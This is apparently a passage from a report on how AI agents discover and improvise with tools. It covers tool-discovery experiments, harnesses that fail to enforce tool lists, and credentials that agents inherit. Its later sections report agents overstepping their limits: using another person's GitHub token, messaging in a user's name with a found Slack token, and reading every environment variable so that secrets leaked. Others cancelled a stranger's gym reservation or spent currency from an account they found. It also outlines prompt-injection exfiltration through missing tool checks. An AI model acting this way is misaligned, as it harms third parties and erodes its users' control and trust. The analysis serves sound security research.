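**Do agents discover tools or repeat familiar routines?** General skill and familiar routines are competing explanations, although one chain of tools can involve both. A good experiment would replace ffmpeg and Whisper with obscure programs that do the same jobs and whose manuals are on the disk. If agents still transcribed the message about as often, familiar routines would be a poor explanation. A large drop in success would count against general skill.

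**Had the agent already been given the capability?** For Marrakesh, the answer depends on whether listing a shell covers everything the shell can run or only the uses the builder expected. This disagreement is partly about what a builder's list means, so more facts about the laptop would not settle it.

**Did the agent have permission?** If leaving a key where an agent can find it counts as permission, using the key isn't overreach, and the remedy is to store keys more carefully. Otherwise, the agent needed another reason to think the owner would agree.

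**What do capability tests reveal?** A test that offers only a few tools may not show what a skilled agent would do with more. If the tasks are familiar, the agent can look more inventive than it is. A clean test machine lacks the forgotten access keys that a real laptop may hold, and a score that counts only completed tasks doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its permission. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it now combines testing before release with limited, monitored use.

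## Do agents discover tools or repeat familiar routines?

Three well-known projects from 2023 improved how language models use tools, but none tested whether a model would look for a tool unprompted. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) describes one of the three, Toolformer, as a training method that teaches a model when and how to call tools. Toolformer's researchers chose the tools. *SING* (2026), a paper on finding tools in large collections, groups Toolformer with methods that train models to imitate valid calls, and notes that such methods mostly assume the tools are already available.

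*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* divided the work between a model that makes a tool and a model that uses it. The first model was told to make a tool, so its success shows only that it could do so on request. Voyager, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, had more freedom. It set its own objectives, wrote code to reach them and saved the scripts that worked. But GPT-4 already knew the game. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give the example of rotten flesh, an item that players usually get by killing zombies. A new player has to discover this, but GPT-4 had learned it in training.

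Psychologists treat using a tool and inventing one as different skills. In the research that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues review, children who are shown a tool can use it years before they can invent an equivalent one. Rooks don't use tools in the wild but have invented them in captivity. Some people with brain injuries can no longer use a tool even though they understand its purpose. These findings don't predict how a language model will behave, but they are a good reason to measure the two skills separately.

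### Splitting success into parts

Suppose an agent can finish a task either by building a tool or by slow manual work, which Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call grinding. Three events matter in each run. The agent may hold all the parts the tool needs, it may build the tool, and it may win, which means finishing the task within its budget. They define

$$C = \Pr(\text{hold}), \quad R = \Pr(\text{build} \mid \text{hold}), \quad E = \Pr(\text{win} \mid \text{build}), \quad S = \Pr(\text{win})$$

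*C* is curiosity, *R* is recognition, *E* is efficiency and *S* is overall success. The definitions are looser than these names imply. An agent that picks up the parts by accident still scores for curiosity, and one that combines them at random can score for recognition.

An agent wins either with the tool or without it, so

$$S = \Pr(\text{win} \cap \text{build}) + \Pr(\text{win} \cap \neg\text{build})$$

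It can't build the tool without holding the parts. The first term is therefore the chance of holding the parts, times the chance of then building the tool, times the chance of then winning, or *CRE*. If *G* stands for the second term, the chance that the agent wins without building the tool, then

$$S = CRE + G$$

An agent with *C* = 0.9, *R* = 0.3, *E* = 0.8 and *G* = 0.4 wins with the tool in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 21.6% of runs and without it in 40%, for a total of 61.6%. An agent that never builds anything but wins 61.6% of runs by grinding gets the same score, so a test that reports only success can't distinguish the two.

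Better recognition may also raise overall success only slightly. The agent in this example builds the tool in 27% of runs and wins about 55% of the others. If its recognition doubled to 0.6 and its win rates with and without the tool stayed the same, it would build the tool in 54% of runs, but overall success would rise only from 61.6% to about 68.4%, because it would have won many of the additional tool-building runs anyway.

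### The locked doors

To measure these quantities, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues made a text game called Lomekwi, named after the site of the earliest documented human tool use. The agent is in a vault and has to open all *n* of its locked doors. Examining a door takes one action and produces a shard, which is one of two to four types, and a key to a random door, possibly one whose key the agent already has. Picking things up takes no actions. Using a key on a door or combining two objects takes one action.

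One pair of shard types combines to make a machine, and using the machine on any door produces that door's key. The instructions don't mention the machine, but they list "combine" among the available actions, so the agent only has to decide that combining things is worth trying.

The budget makes grinding possible but risky. When the agent has *k* of the *n* keys, the next key is new with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*, so finding a new one takes *n*/(*n* − *k*) examinations on average. Adding these up for all the keys gives *nHₙ*, where *Hₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Opening the doors takes another *n* actions. The agent gets 20% more than this average, rounded down:

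$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n + n) \rfloor$$

For ten doors, grinding takes about 39 actions on average, and the budget is 47. An agent that reserves ten actions for opening doors has 37 left to find the keys, which is enough about 81% of the time. With four types of shard, building the machine takes at most about 32 actions on average, and the chance of running out of actions is around 1%. Building is the better plan in every version of the game the researchers used.

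They also gave every type of object a new random name in each run, so that a model couldn't guess what it did from the name. When the names were invented words such as "mifkand", Claude Opus won 24 of 40 runs, but it sometimes made up a fantasy game, including a hint about a "masterglyph" that never appeared. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of what it was holding and won none. Single letters worked best, with 26 wins and no invented rules, so the researchers used letters everywhere else. The made-up games are good evidence that familiar patterns affect what models do, since a few fantasy-sounding words were enough to prompt them.

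The researchers ran each model 180 times. Larger models generally succeeded more often, but they did not build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8, the largest of the three Anthropic models, built it less often than Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the one with 27 billion parameters (27B) built it less often than the 4B model. Larger models were generally at least as good as smaller ones at collecting the parts and at using the machine once they had it, but they were less likely to build it once they had the parts. In a harder version, where the agent first has to make two intermediate parts, Sonnet and Opus mostly fell behind Haiku at the first step.

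Larger models tend to build less, but in the Qwen3.5 family building seems to rise with size before it falls. The smallest model in that family, Qwen3.5 2B, built the machine too rarely to give a usable estimate of efficiency. The researchers left it and three other Qwen models out of their graphs for this reason.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

In a second experiment, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues removed the need to collect parts. They asked Qwen models to do long division with dividends of 8 to 16 digits and offered them 4 to 20 tools with names like `tool_x`. Every tool had the same description, which read in part "Calling it may or may not help". The models could try the tools or work out the answer themselves.

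None of the tools worked, and each returned "no result". The researchers scored each run once for every tool, as though that tool had been the working one. A model that tried three of 12 tools would have found the right one in three of the 12 cases, so it scored 3/12. This is a legitimate way to save computation, because a run looks the same up to the moment the model calls the working tool. But it means that recognition in this experiment is essentially the share of tools the model tried before it answered.

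Larger Qwen3.5 models tried fewer tools. The last column of the table shows the results when the models were also told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one.

| Model | Tool calls per run | Recognition | Recognition with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

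With the original prompt, overall success rose from 0.46 for the 2B model to 0.88 for the 27B model, and the 27B model also tried the fewest tools. The added sentence raised the 27B model's average from 0.2 calls to 5.6, so it was evidently able to search through the tools but mostly didn't without that sentence.

### Why the larger models stopped looking

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues think capable models stop looking for tools because they can do the work by hand. The 2B model solved only 35 of its 180 problems by hand and needed a tool for the rest. The 27B model solved 157 by hand and never called a tool in 154 runs. When it learned that one tool would work, it tried tools as an extra chance that took little effort, but it still solved 119 problems by hand.

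For the 27B model this looks sensible. It was already right almost nine times in ten, had no sign that the tools did arithmetic, and was instructed to act efficiently. Counting each of those runs as a failure of recognition probably understates its ability to discover tools. The researchers reply that grinding is often shortsighted because harder problems eventually need a reusable method, which is true in general, but each run had only one problem.

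Qwen3 32B, an older model, solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet its recognition was only 0.06, compared with 0.93 for the 8B model in the same family. With the added sentence, its recognition rose to 0.85. It needed the tools and could use them, but it kept attempting divisions that it got wrong. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, which fits the logs, but they did not test the explanation by varying confidence.

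One suggestion is to ask a model to estimate its chances of solving the problem by hand before it decides whether to use a tool. This may not work well. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that models' direct answers about whether they need a tool are a poor guide to whether they actually need one. Asking also changed the models' decisions about calling tools in up to nearly half of the samples, so it would interfere with the behaviour it was meant to explain.

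Not all capable models favor manual work, either. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool about 19.8% of the time even when every available tool was irrelevant to the question. How often a model calls a tool seems to depend a lot on how the tools are presented and on the expectations the prompt sets.

Other results also suggest that a model's general ability poorly predicts whether it will find unusual tools. In *CreativityBench* (2026), Qian, Ha and colleagues had models solve everyday problems with objects meant for something else, such as opening a sealed box with a key. The models often picked a plausible object but couldn't identify which part of it would work, or why. Scores soon stopped improving as models got larger, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models did worse at finding novel tools than Qwen3 32B. Yet Qwen3 32B hardly tried any tools in the division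 experiment, so "recognition" is probably not a single trait.

The division experiment is also limited to Qwen models under 35B parameters, and the researchers turned off step-by-step thinking in the newer ones. Its tools lack the descriptive names, manuals and error messages that most programs on a real computer have. An agent that ignores `tool_x` might well open the manual for a program called `pdftotext`.

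### Ignoring a useful find

Agents also leave useful things unused even when their purpose is obvious. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard agent tests and recorded whether agents saw them and then opened or ran them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution file in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and calendars, the documentation described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read this description in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%.

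Some agents may have held back because using a ready-made answer looked like cheating, but that can't easily explain the other differences Engländer and colleagues found. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason more raised its use of the planted file in Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs. This result makes it more likely that turning off thinking lowered recognition in the division experiment, at least for some models.

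Adding a dedicated file editor to the shell had the opposite effect. In software repair tasks, agents with the editor solved more problems but were less likely to use the planted solutions they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a familiar editor go straight to editing and spend less time examining their surroundings. They also found that a model trained only on AppWorld's narrow range of tasks used planted solutions less often than the same model trained on a broader range. In both comparisons, agents made less use of unexpected solutions when the setup encouraged a familiar routine.

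Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found more direct evidence of such routines when they analysed about 154,000 runs by coding agents for *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (2026). For instance, OpenAI's GPT models tend to change code with a specific patch command and format, and perform better when the harness supports it. Gupta and colleagues call such preferences a by-product of training. This supports the view that agents often choose tools by habit, though an agent with strong habits may still be able to discover other tools when those habits fail.

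### Minecraft circuits

In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), Zhou, Tang and colleagues had agents build circuits in Minecraft out of redstone, the game's version of electrical wiring. The agents had to light a number of lamps at once or in a timed sequence. Models know the basic rules of redstone from training, but that isn't quite enough for bigger circuits, where the details matter more. A signal loses one unit of strength per block and disappears after 15. A repeater restores it, but only passes it in one direction and adds a delay. In one failed attempt at a circuit with 32 lamps, the agent placed repeaters backwards and cut off 24 of the lamps.

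The agents ran in Claude Code and could test each device up to 50 times. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 26.0% of attempts. It reached 52.5% with hints that named a topic to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", but didn't give the answer. When the agent could also send questions to a second agent that ran controlled experiments and recorded the findings, success rose to 64.0%. No model solved the hardest level even with all this help.

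Like the extra sentence in the division experiment, the hints showed the model where to look but left it to find the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that knowing what to investigate is becoming a major obstacle for the strongest models. Their results support the claim that it is an obstacle, but are less clear on whether it is growing, since the hints added about as much for Gemini 3 Pro (26.5 points) as for Qwen3 32B (27.0), the weakest model they tested. The stronger models differed mainly in having less left to gain after receiving all the help.

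Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint may also remind the agent to explore, so the 26.5 points don't measure a single skill. They kept Minecraft's normal rules, so the agents could have relied on memorised solutions, and they plan to randomise the rules in later work. The agents also knew from the start that they had to build a device, so the study provides little evidence of whether they would have thought of building one themselves.

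### Newer models in unfamiliar worlds

Researchers can rule out recall almost completely by changing the rules. In *ExplorationBench* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues gave ten AI systems a small programming language with a manual that was wrong in many places. For example, the command `EMIT(100)` prints 127 because a hidden rule alters every whole number. The systems could run their own test programs over four rounds, and then had to solve 70 new problems without running anything.

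Before exploring, Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8% of the problems. Afterwards it solved 89.0% in the best of its three attempts and 49.0% in the worst. Systems that had the same number of turns but couldn't run programs solved between 0.5% and 11.0%. Recall can't explain a gain this large, since anything a model remembered about ordinary programming languages would have misled it under the altered rules. This is the strongest evidence so far that current models can discover how an unfamiliar tool works.

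The systems also seem to have benefited from choosing their own experiments. When Zhang and colleagues had each system repeat the test programs from its best attempt, without choosing what to test next, median accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 67.4% when the systems chose. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because the 67.4% comes from the best of three attempts and the 41.2% from a single attempt. In a second world, with altered rules of logic, choosing the experiments made almost no difference.

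All of these systems explored because the test required it. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that requirement in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026). They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them to "Explore freely and report what you learn". In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. For example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models could push and throw things and design their own apparatus.

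OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, Astra built a flat pan to compare how heavily two balls pressed on it. One ball drifted off, so Astra added walls and tried again. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a ball in the same room start moving by itself and carried on with the tests it had planned.

Astra's lead over the other models may be smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 5 also identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge, another OpenAI model, rejected the evidence in all of Claude's reports and accepted it in 97.6% of Astra's. Astra may have been far more careful, or the judge may have favoured Astra's writing style. The study had no human checks to help settle this.

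Building apparatus was a poor sign of discovery. Claude Opus 5 built working apparatus in 44 explorations, and Astra did so in only 11. The prompt explained at length how to build things, so the models didn't need to come up with the idea. When Yang and colleagues removed the option to build, Astra's discovery rate fell from 16.7% to 4.8%. These percentages match seven and two discoveries in 42 runs, so the difference could be luck. Telling Astra that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue raised the rate to 28.6%.

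Training may be one reason models explore so little without a goal. In an example from *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model trained only to complete household tasks in a text game had 50 steps to explore a bedroom freely. It looked at the room once and reported that it was done. The harness also affects such results. In *Twin* (2026), a model scored 7.8% on games with unexplained controls when it played directly and 61.1% in a coding harness.

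Agents that improvise tools in everyday use usually have a goal, and they often have good reason to expect that something useful is installed. The agent that answered the voice message had both, so it was more like the Qwen models that knew one tool would work than a model exploring a strange room. The low rates of unprompted discovery in these experiments therefore don't show that such improvisation is rare. But the voice-message agent relied on well-known programs, so its improvisation isn't good evidence of discovery.

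### An experiment to separate discovery from recall

Renaming programs would show whether an agent depends on familiar commands, but the agent could still follow a familiar plan. For example, it could look for a program that unpacks compressed files, whatever the program is called. A better experiment would use three versions of the same task. Suppose the agent has to find a number in a compressed data file, on a machine where every program has a manual. The file could be in an ordinary format with the usual programs installed, in an ordinary format with the programs renamed, or in an invented format that takes an unfamiliar series of steps to read. Different kinds of agent should do well on different versions.

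| Version of the task | Agent that repeats commands | Agent that repeats plans | Agent that can discover tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary format, usual programs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ordinary format, renamed programs | Mostly fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Invented format, unfamiliar steps | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Often succeeds |

In half the runs, the prompt should add that the installed programs can read the file. An agent that succeeds only with this sentence can work out how to use the tools but doesn't think to look for them. If an agent fails either way, it may be unable to work out how to use the tools, or the task may be too hard. More runs with complete instructions would show which.

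Decoding the file by hand should be possible but slow, and the experimenters should record how often agents succeed that way and how much of the budget it uses. They could then count manual work as a failure of recognition only when it wastes the budget or produces a wrong answer. The tools should work, and the models should include current ones with thinking turned on. With complete logs, the experimenters could also tell whether an agent read a manual and tested what it found, or typed a command it already knew.

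The experiment would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran each model 180 times, spread over nine versions of the door game or 25 combinations of difficulty and number of tools.

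## Had the agent already been given the capability?

An agent can have more capabilities than its tool list suggests, either because the software runs functions that aren't on the list or because a listed tool gives access to much more than its name implies. Both gaps exist before the agent does anything, so a builder can look for them in advance.

### A list the model reads and a list the software enforces

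A model receives its tool list as ordinary text in its input. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* gives an example with 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) before the conversation starts. Training makes models likely to use only the listed tools, but the list can't stop a model from writing a name that isn't on it.

Other software has to do that. Suppose the list contains only `read_page`, which fetches web pages, and the model asks for `read_mail`.

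| Stage | What happens | Possible check on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The provider adds the description of `read_page` to the conversation | None |
| Generation | The model writes `read_` and then `mail` | The provider's software can rule out any token that doesn't lead to a listed name |
| Response | The provider sends the finished call to the harness | The provider can compare the name with the list |
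| Lookup | The harness looks for a function called `read_mail` | The harness can compare the name with the list |
| Execution | The function runs and contacts the mail server | None, because the server checks only the account or key |

The harness has the last chance to check the name because the model only "requests that you run the tool on its behalf", as AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* puts it. The check is short:

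```
if name not in tool_list:
    return "No such tool"
return functions[name](**arguments)
```

Without the first two lines, the harness runs any function it can find under that name, and `functions` may hold far more than `tool_list`.

The check during generation is called constrained sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*). If *A* is the set of tokens that keep the output valid, the software sets all others to zero and rescales the rest:

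$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A$$

If the model gives `mail` 90% and `page` 6% after writing `read_`, and only `read_page` is on the tool list, `page` rises to 100%. The name is valid, but the conversation still contains everything that made `mail` likely. Czapla saw this effect with OpenAI's models, which constrain their tool calls by default. One model, pushed towards a function it didn't have, fetched a sample web page repeatedly until it ran out of calls.

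### Czapla's finding

The first unlisted call Czapla noticed added a note to a document in a notebook program. In his February 2026 article, he reports similar calls from three sizes of Claude model and, with more contrived setups, from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In the most realistic demonstration, Claude was connected to GitHub and had permission only to list issues (bug reports and requests). It called a different GitHub function and gave Czapla his own email address.

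He had to switch off the name check in his own software to run these demonstrations, so they show what would happen in a harness without one. A developer can easily build such a harness by mistake. The harness needs descriptions of the permitted tools and a collection of functions it can run. If it builds the collection from the descriptions, the two match. But when the functions are on a separate server, it is convenient to pass in a short list of descriptions and the whole collection. The code looks fine and works in testing because the model nearly always calls only the listed tools.

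Czapla says models refuse "virtually all the time", even when the user insists that the function exists. Changing one punctuation mark turned a forbidden call into a refusal. Forbidden calls are therefore hard to find by testing. If a conversation leads to a forbidden call 1% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals.

Measurements on ordinary tasks also suggest that such calls are rare, at least for some models. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, counted calls to tools that didn't exist. Five Anthropic models made none in 2,599 calls, which puts the true rate below about 0.115% with 95% confidence. Alibaba's Qwen3 models ranged from 0% for the smallest and largest to 1.87% for the one with 14 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Czapla, who was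 looking for conversations that would cause the behaviour, because an average over ordinary tasks is a poor guide to what happens when someone steers the model on purpose.

Steering matters because some developers rely on tool lists for security. Willison warns against giving one agent private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out, because instructions on a malicious web page could then make the agent send the data to an attacker. A common defence is to leave the tools for one of these three off the agent's list. Czapla points out that if the harness doesn't enforce the list, an attacker only has to get the model to call the missing function once.

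### Remedies and replies

Czapla's fix is to have the provider erase unlisted names, which takes one line of code. Akash and Gupta tested a similar fix. Their software checked each name and, if the tool didn't exist, returned a short "tool not found" message so that the model could try again. The Qwen3 models invented 14 tools in 973 calls without the check and none in 945 calls with it. The message didn't need to list the real tools.

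Constrained sampling is stronger in principle but harder to use with many tools. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version, it took half a minute to prepare for a single tool. It failed with 100 tools, first because they had too many optional parameters and then, after he made every parameter required, because the limit was 20 tools. Twenty tools were still too complex. Fifteen worked, but they took a minute to prepare and doubled the model's response time.

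Most of these limits remain. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* still allows at most 20 strict tools, which Claude calls using constrained sampling, and 24 optional parameters per request. Anthropic keeps the prepared rules for 24 hours after their last use, so the delay falls mainly on the first request. *Structured outputs* advises developers who reach the limits to make only critical tools strict and rely on Claude's "natural adherence" for simpler ones. This is reasonable advice for avoiding badly formed calls, but natural adherence failed in Czapla's tests.

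According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the name in a strict call is always valid. The page doesn't specify whether this holds when a request mixes strict and ordinary tools, so a harness that mixes them should check names itself. There is some independent evidence that strict mode works. When the programmer Armin Ronacher continued one user's session, Claude Opus 4.8 added made-up arguments to its calls around 20% of the time, and strict mode eliminated these errors in his runs. OpenAI's default may not cover every case, since a developer on its forum describes a call to a nonexistent "search" tool in *Responses*.

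Czapla reported the problem to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. None of them seems to have replied publicly. Anthropic's strict mode already existed when he wrote his article, so it isn't a reply.

### What a program inherits

Checking names does little when the list includes a shell, as it did in Marrakesh. In that case, what a command can do depends on the operating system.

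As with the commands in Codex, a program normally inherits the user account and environment variables of the program that started it. A user can see this in a terminal:

```
$ export PAYROLL_KEY=abc123
$ bash -c 'echo $PAYROLL_KEY'
abc123
```

The first command stores a key. The second starts a new shell, which prints the key although nobody gave it one. A coding agent started from the same terminal would receive the key too.

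Access to files also depends mostly on the account the agent runs under. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* sums this up as "The agent runs as you, with your filesystem permissions and your credentials". Docker sells sandboxes for agents, but it describes the usual setup accurately.

An online service checks whether a key is valid and what its account may do, but it can't check which program the owner meant the key for. So a key that Steinberger had presumably stored for some other program also worked for transcription. Removing a key from the agent's environment variables helps only if the agent can't find it elsewhere. Many people set these variables in a file that their shell reads when it starts, and an agent running under the same account can usually read that file.

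Access can also build up over time. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Apiiro, an application security company, searched GitHub for public copies of these files. It found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 projects, about 2% of the projects that had published such a file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Anthropic says it is looking into ways to prevent this. Even if the file stays private, a password the user approved for one command stays on the disk, where a later session may find it.

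### The missing configuration file

In a case described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant's instructions for the project were to get an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks.

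Then the agent worked on a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file. It looked for the token by reading every environment variable on the computer, which turned up more passwords and keys. Afterwards it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

Reading the secrets was enough to expose them, because the output went to a model on an outside company's servers. The assistant didn't have to print them all. If the token's variable was called `GITLAB_TOKEN`, `printenv GITLAB_TOKEN` would have printed only the token, while `printenv` alone prints every environment variable. A script could have used the token without printing it. Inherited access explains which secrets the assistant could expose, but not why it used the broader command.

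NordLayer, the security company that reported the case, has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that observed the session. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* explains that NordLayer markets AI Scout as a way to see and control what employees and agents send to AI services. The article doesn't name the customer or the assistant, or say whether anyone misused the credentials. The behaviour is still plausible. In a small test, Kevin Roleke planted fake secrets in six projects and recorded what coding agents sent to their providers. When he asked for help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project. That request practically asks an agent to open configuration files, so the result doesn't apply to every task.

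### An inventory for the voice-message assistant

If access explains improvised tool use, a builder should be able to predict such use by listing what the agent can reach. The table lists this for Steinberger's assistant, based on his account on the Lex Fridman Podcast and other times he has told the story. Here "reachable" covers only what the assistant could apparently use even though he hadn't specified it.

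| Type | Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Claude Code's file tools and shell | Specified | He chose Claude Code to do the work |
| | His own command-line programs | Reachable | He says the assistant could use them all |
| | ffmpeg and curl | Reachable | The assistant reported using them |
| | Whisper | Unknown | It was missing, and his accounts differ on whether an installation failed |
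| Files | Images sent over WhatsApp | Specified | He built support for them |
| | The voice recording | Reachable | The assistant reported reading its header |
| | The rest of the laptop's files | Unknown | This depends on the account and its settings |
| Credentials | The OpenAI key | Reachable | The assistant reported finding it |
| | Other keys and passwords | Unknown | He doesn't list any |
| Network | Connections to WhatsApp and Claude | Specified | The relay needs both |
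| | Connections from the shell to other services | Reachable | The upload to OpenAI worked |
| | His other computers | Unknown | He says the agent once moved to one, but gives few details |
| Accounts | WhatsApp, for replies | Specified | The relay sends them |
| | The OpenAI account behind the key | Reachable | It presumably paid for the transcription |
| | Email, code hosting and other accounts | Unknown | He doesn't say which were logged in |

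Every part of the reported chain is listed as specified or reachable, as the access explanation predicts. But this is a weak test, because several rows come from the assistant's own report of what it used. A fair test would need an inventory made before the trip. A third of the rows are also unknown, including those that matter most for security, such as other passwords and the rest of the files.

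The inventory is more useful for predicting what else the assistant could have done. With ffmpeg it could have cut a video or extracted its sound. With curl and the key it could probably have used OpenAI's other models, for example to generate images, at Steinberger's expense. He could also have used the table to decide what to remove, starting with any password the assistant was unlikely to need.

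The inventory doesn't show which of these possibilities an agent will think of. Each new program adds one row to it but makes many new chains possible. Going from 50 programs to 51 adds 7,350 ordered chains of three different programs, because the new program can take any of the three positions and 50 × 49 ordered pairs can fill the other two.

Recording each item's inputs and outputs would help. ffmpeg turns Opus into WAV and OpenAI's service turns WAV into text, so a builder could search for a path from a voice message to text and find one. But the builder would have to think of asking about voice messages, and Steinberger wasn't thinking about sound. A programming language such as Python makes the search even less useful because it can convert almost anything into almost anything else, so the search would find nearly every path. An inventory also leaves out anything the agent downloads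 later and any security flaw the agent discovers.

The access explanation is therefore right about the parts but leaves out how the assistant combined them. Steinberger had given the assistant everything it needed to transcribe speech except the idea of putting those parts together. Whether that counts as giving it the capability depends on why one is asking. Someone deciding which keys to leave on a laptop should say yes, because the parts limit what can go wrong. Forecasting what agents will do also requires knowing about the model.

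### What narrower access costs

People often want an agent because it can reach so much. Fridman says the power of OpenClaw, as Steinberger's assistant is now called, comes largely from users being able to give it access to "all of your stuff". Steinberger similarly points out how much the assistant could do in Marrakesh, although he had built almost nothing. If he had limited it to the tools he had planned for, it could not have answered the voice message.

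He could have restored that ability safely enough with a tool that accepts a recording, returns text and keeps the key out of the agent's reach, but he would have had to know in advance that he wanted it. Planned tools replace broad access only for tasks the builder has foreseen, and a personal assistant gets many that nobody foresaw.

People also look for ways around restrictions that block useful work. In a second case from NordLayer, an assistant's official connection to a company's internal documentation seemed to block access to the pages an employee wanted. The employee asked whether a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee thought of the workaround, so this isn't a case of the agent improvising with tools, but the restriction still failed. TechRadar recommends that companies provide approved routes as well as restrictions,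 which seems right because the employee needed the documents.

Some kinds of access are much easier to remove than others. The assistant that reviewed code needed the GitLab token but not the human resources token in the same file, which the engineer could have moved elsewhere without affecting the review. A shell or an open network connection is harder to give up because so many tasks use it. Builders can therefore remove a lot of risk with little disruption by starting with credentials unrelated to the agent's work. It is harder to decide what to do about something like Steinberger's OpenAI key, which helped the agent with a task he hadn't planned but could equally have helped it with one he didn't want.

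## Did the agent have permission?

In Marrakesh, the OpenAI key and the recording both belonged to the man who wanted the answer. In other documented cases, agents used things that belonged to someone else. An agent can lack permission in two ways. The user may not want it to take some step, even with the user's own things, or the step may involve another person's account or property, in which case the user's agreement isn't enough.

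| Task | Obstacle | What the agent used | Owner | Harm | Did the agent disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a voice message | No support for audio | An OpenAI key | The user | One more company received a recording | When the user asked |
| Find internal information | No tool for looking it up | A Slack token | The user | A message went out in the user's name | Not reported |
| Complete a task on GitHub | Not logged in | A GitHub token | Another person | The action appeared under the wrong name | Not reported |
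| Get a user into a gym class | Fourth on the waiting list | A flaw in the booking system | The gym, and the member in first place | A stranger lost a place for good | Immediately |
| Publish programs on a test network | No test currency | Money in an account it found | Someone unknown | Currency with no market value | No |

### The user's own things

Steinberger tells the voice message story as a success, and transcribing one short question costs very little, so he would presumably have let the agent use his key if it had asked. The upload is harder to judge because it gave a copy of the message to a third company, OpenAI, in addition to WhatsApp and Anthropic, which already handled his messages. The agent also couldn't check what the recording contained before sending it. It was a question about a restaurant, but people also forward voice messages from friends, which might mention an illness.

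The agent had a good reason to go ahead, because someone who sends a voice message wants the recipient to understand it. A human assistant might use an online transcription service without hesitating, but one in a law firm probably wouldn't, because clients' recordings are confidential. The same step can be fine for one user and a serious breach for another, and the agent may not know which kind of user it is working for.

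Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar step by an agent working inside the company. The agent needed some internal information but had no tool for looking it up. It found an access token for its user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used curl to ask an automated help account there. The token was on the computer for a different tool, and the agent used it to write in the user's name. A human recipient would have thought the user had written the message, but it went to a bot, so the practical harm was small.

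### Other people's things

The other token case in the same system card is harder to defend. Opus 4.6 had a task on GitHub but wasn't logged in. It searched for a token, found one someone had left on the system and used it, although it knew the token belonged to another person. It could have asked the user to log in. GitHub records an action under the account whose token was used, so it would attribute the agent's actions to someone who had nothing to do with the task. The user's approval wouldn't have fixed this, because the user can't authorize an agent to act as someone else.

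Andrew Bird's gym agent also ran on Opus 4.6. It had already found a way to book classes before the gym opened them. Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether he could move up. According to The Indian Express, the agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation and removed the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent as telling Bird, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The agent added that he had already moved from fourth to third. Bird told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

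Calling the removal a test doesn't excuse it. The agent could have shown that the booking system lacked a check by using a reservation whose owner had agreed, such as a friend's. The message also describes the removal as progress for Bird, which suggests that it was more than a test.

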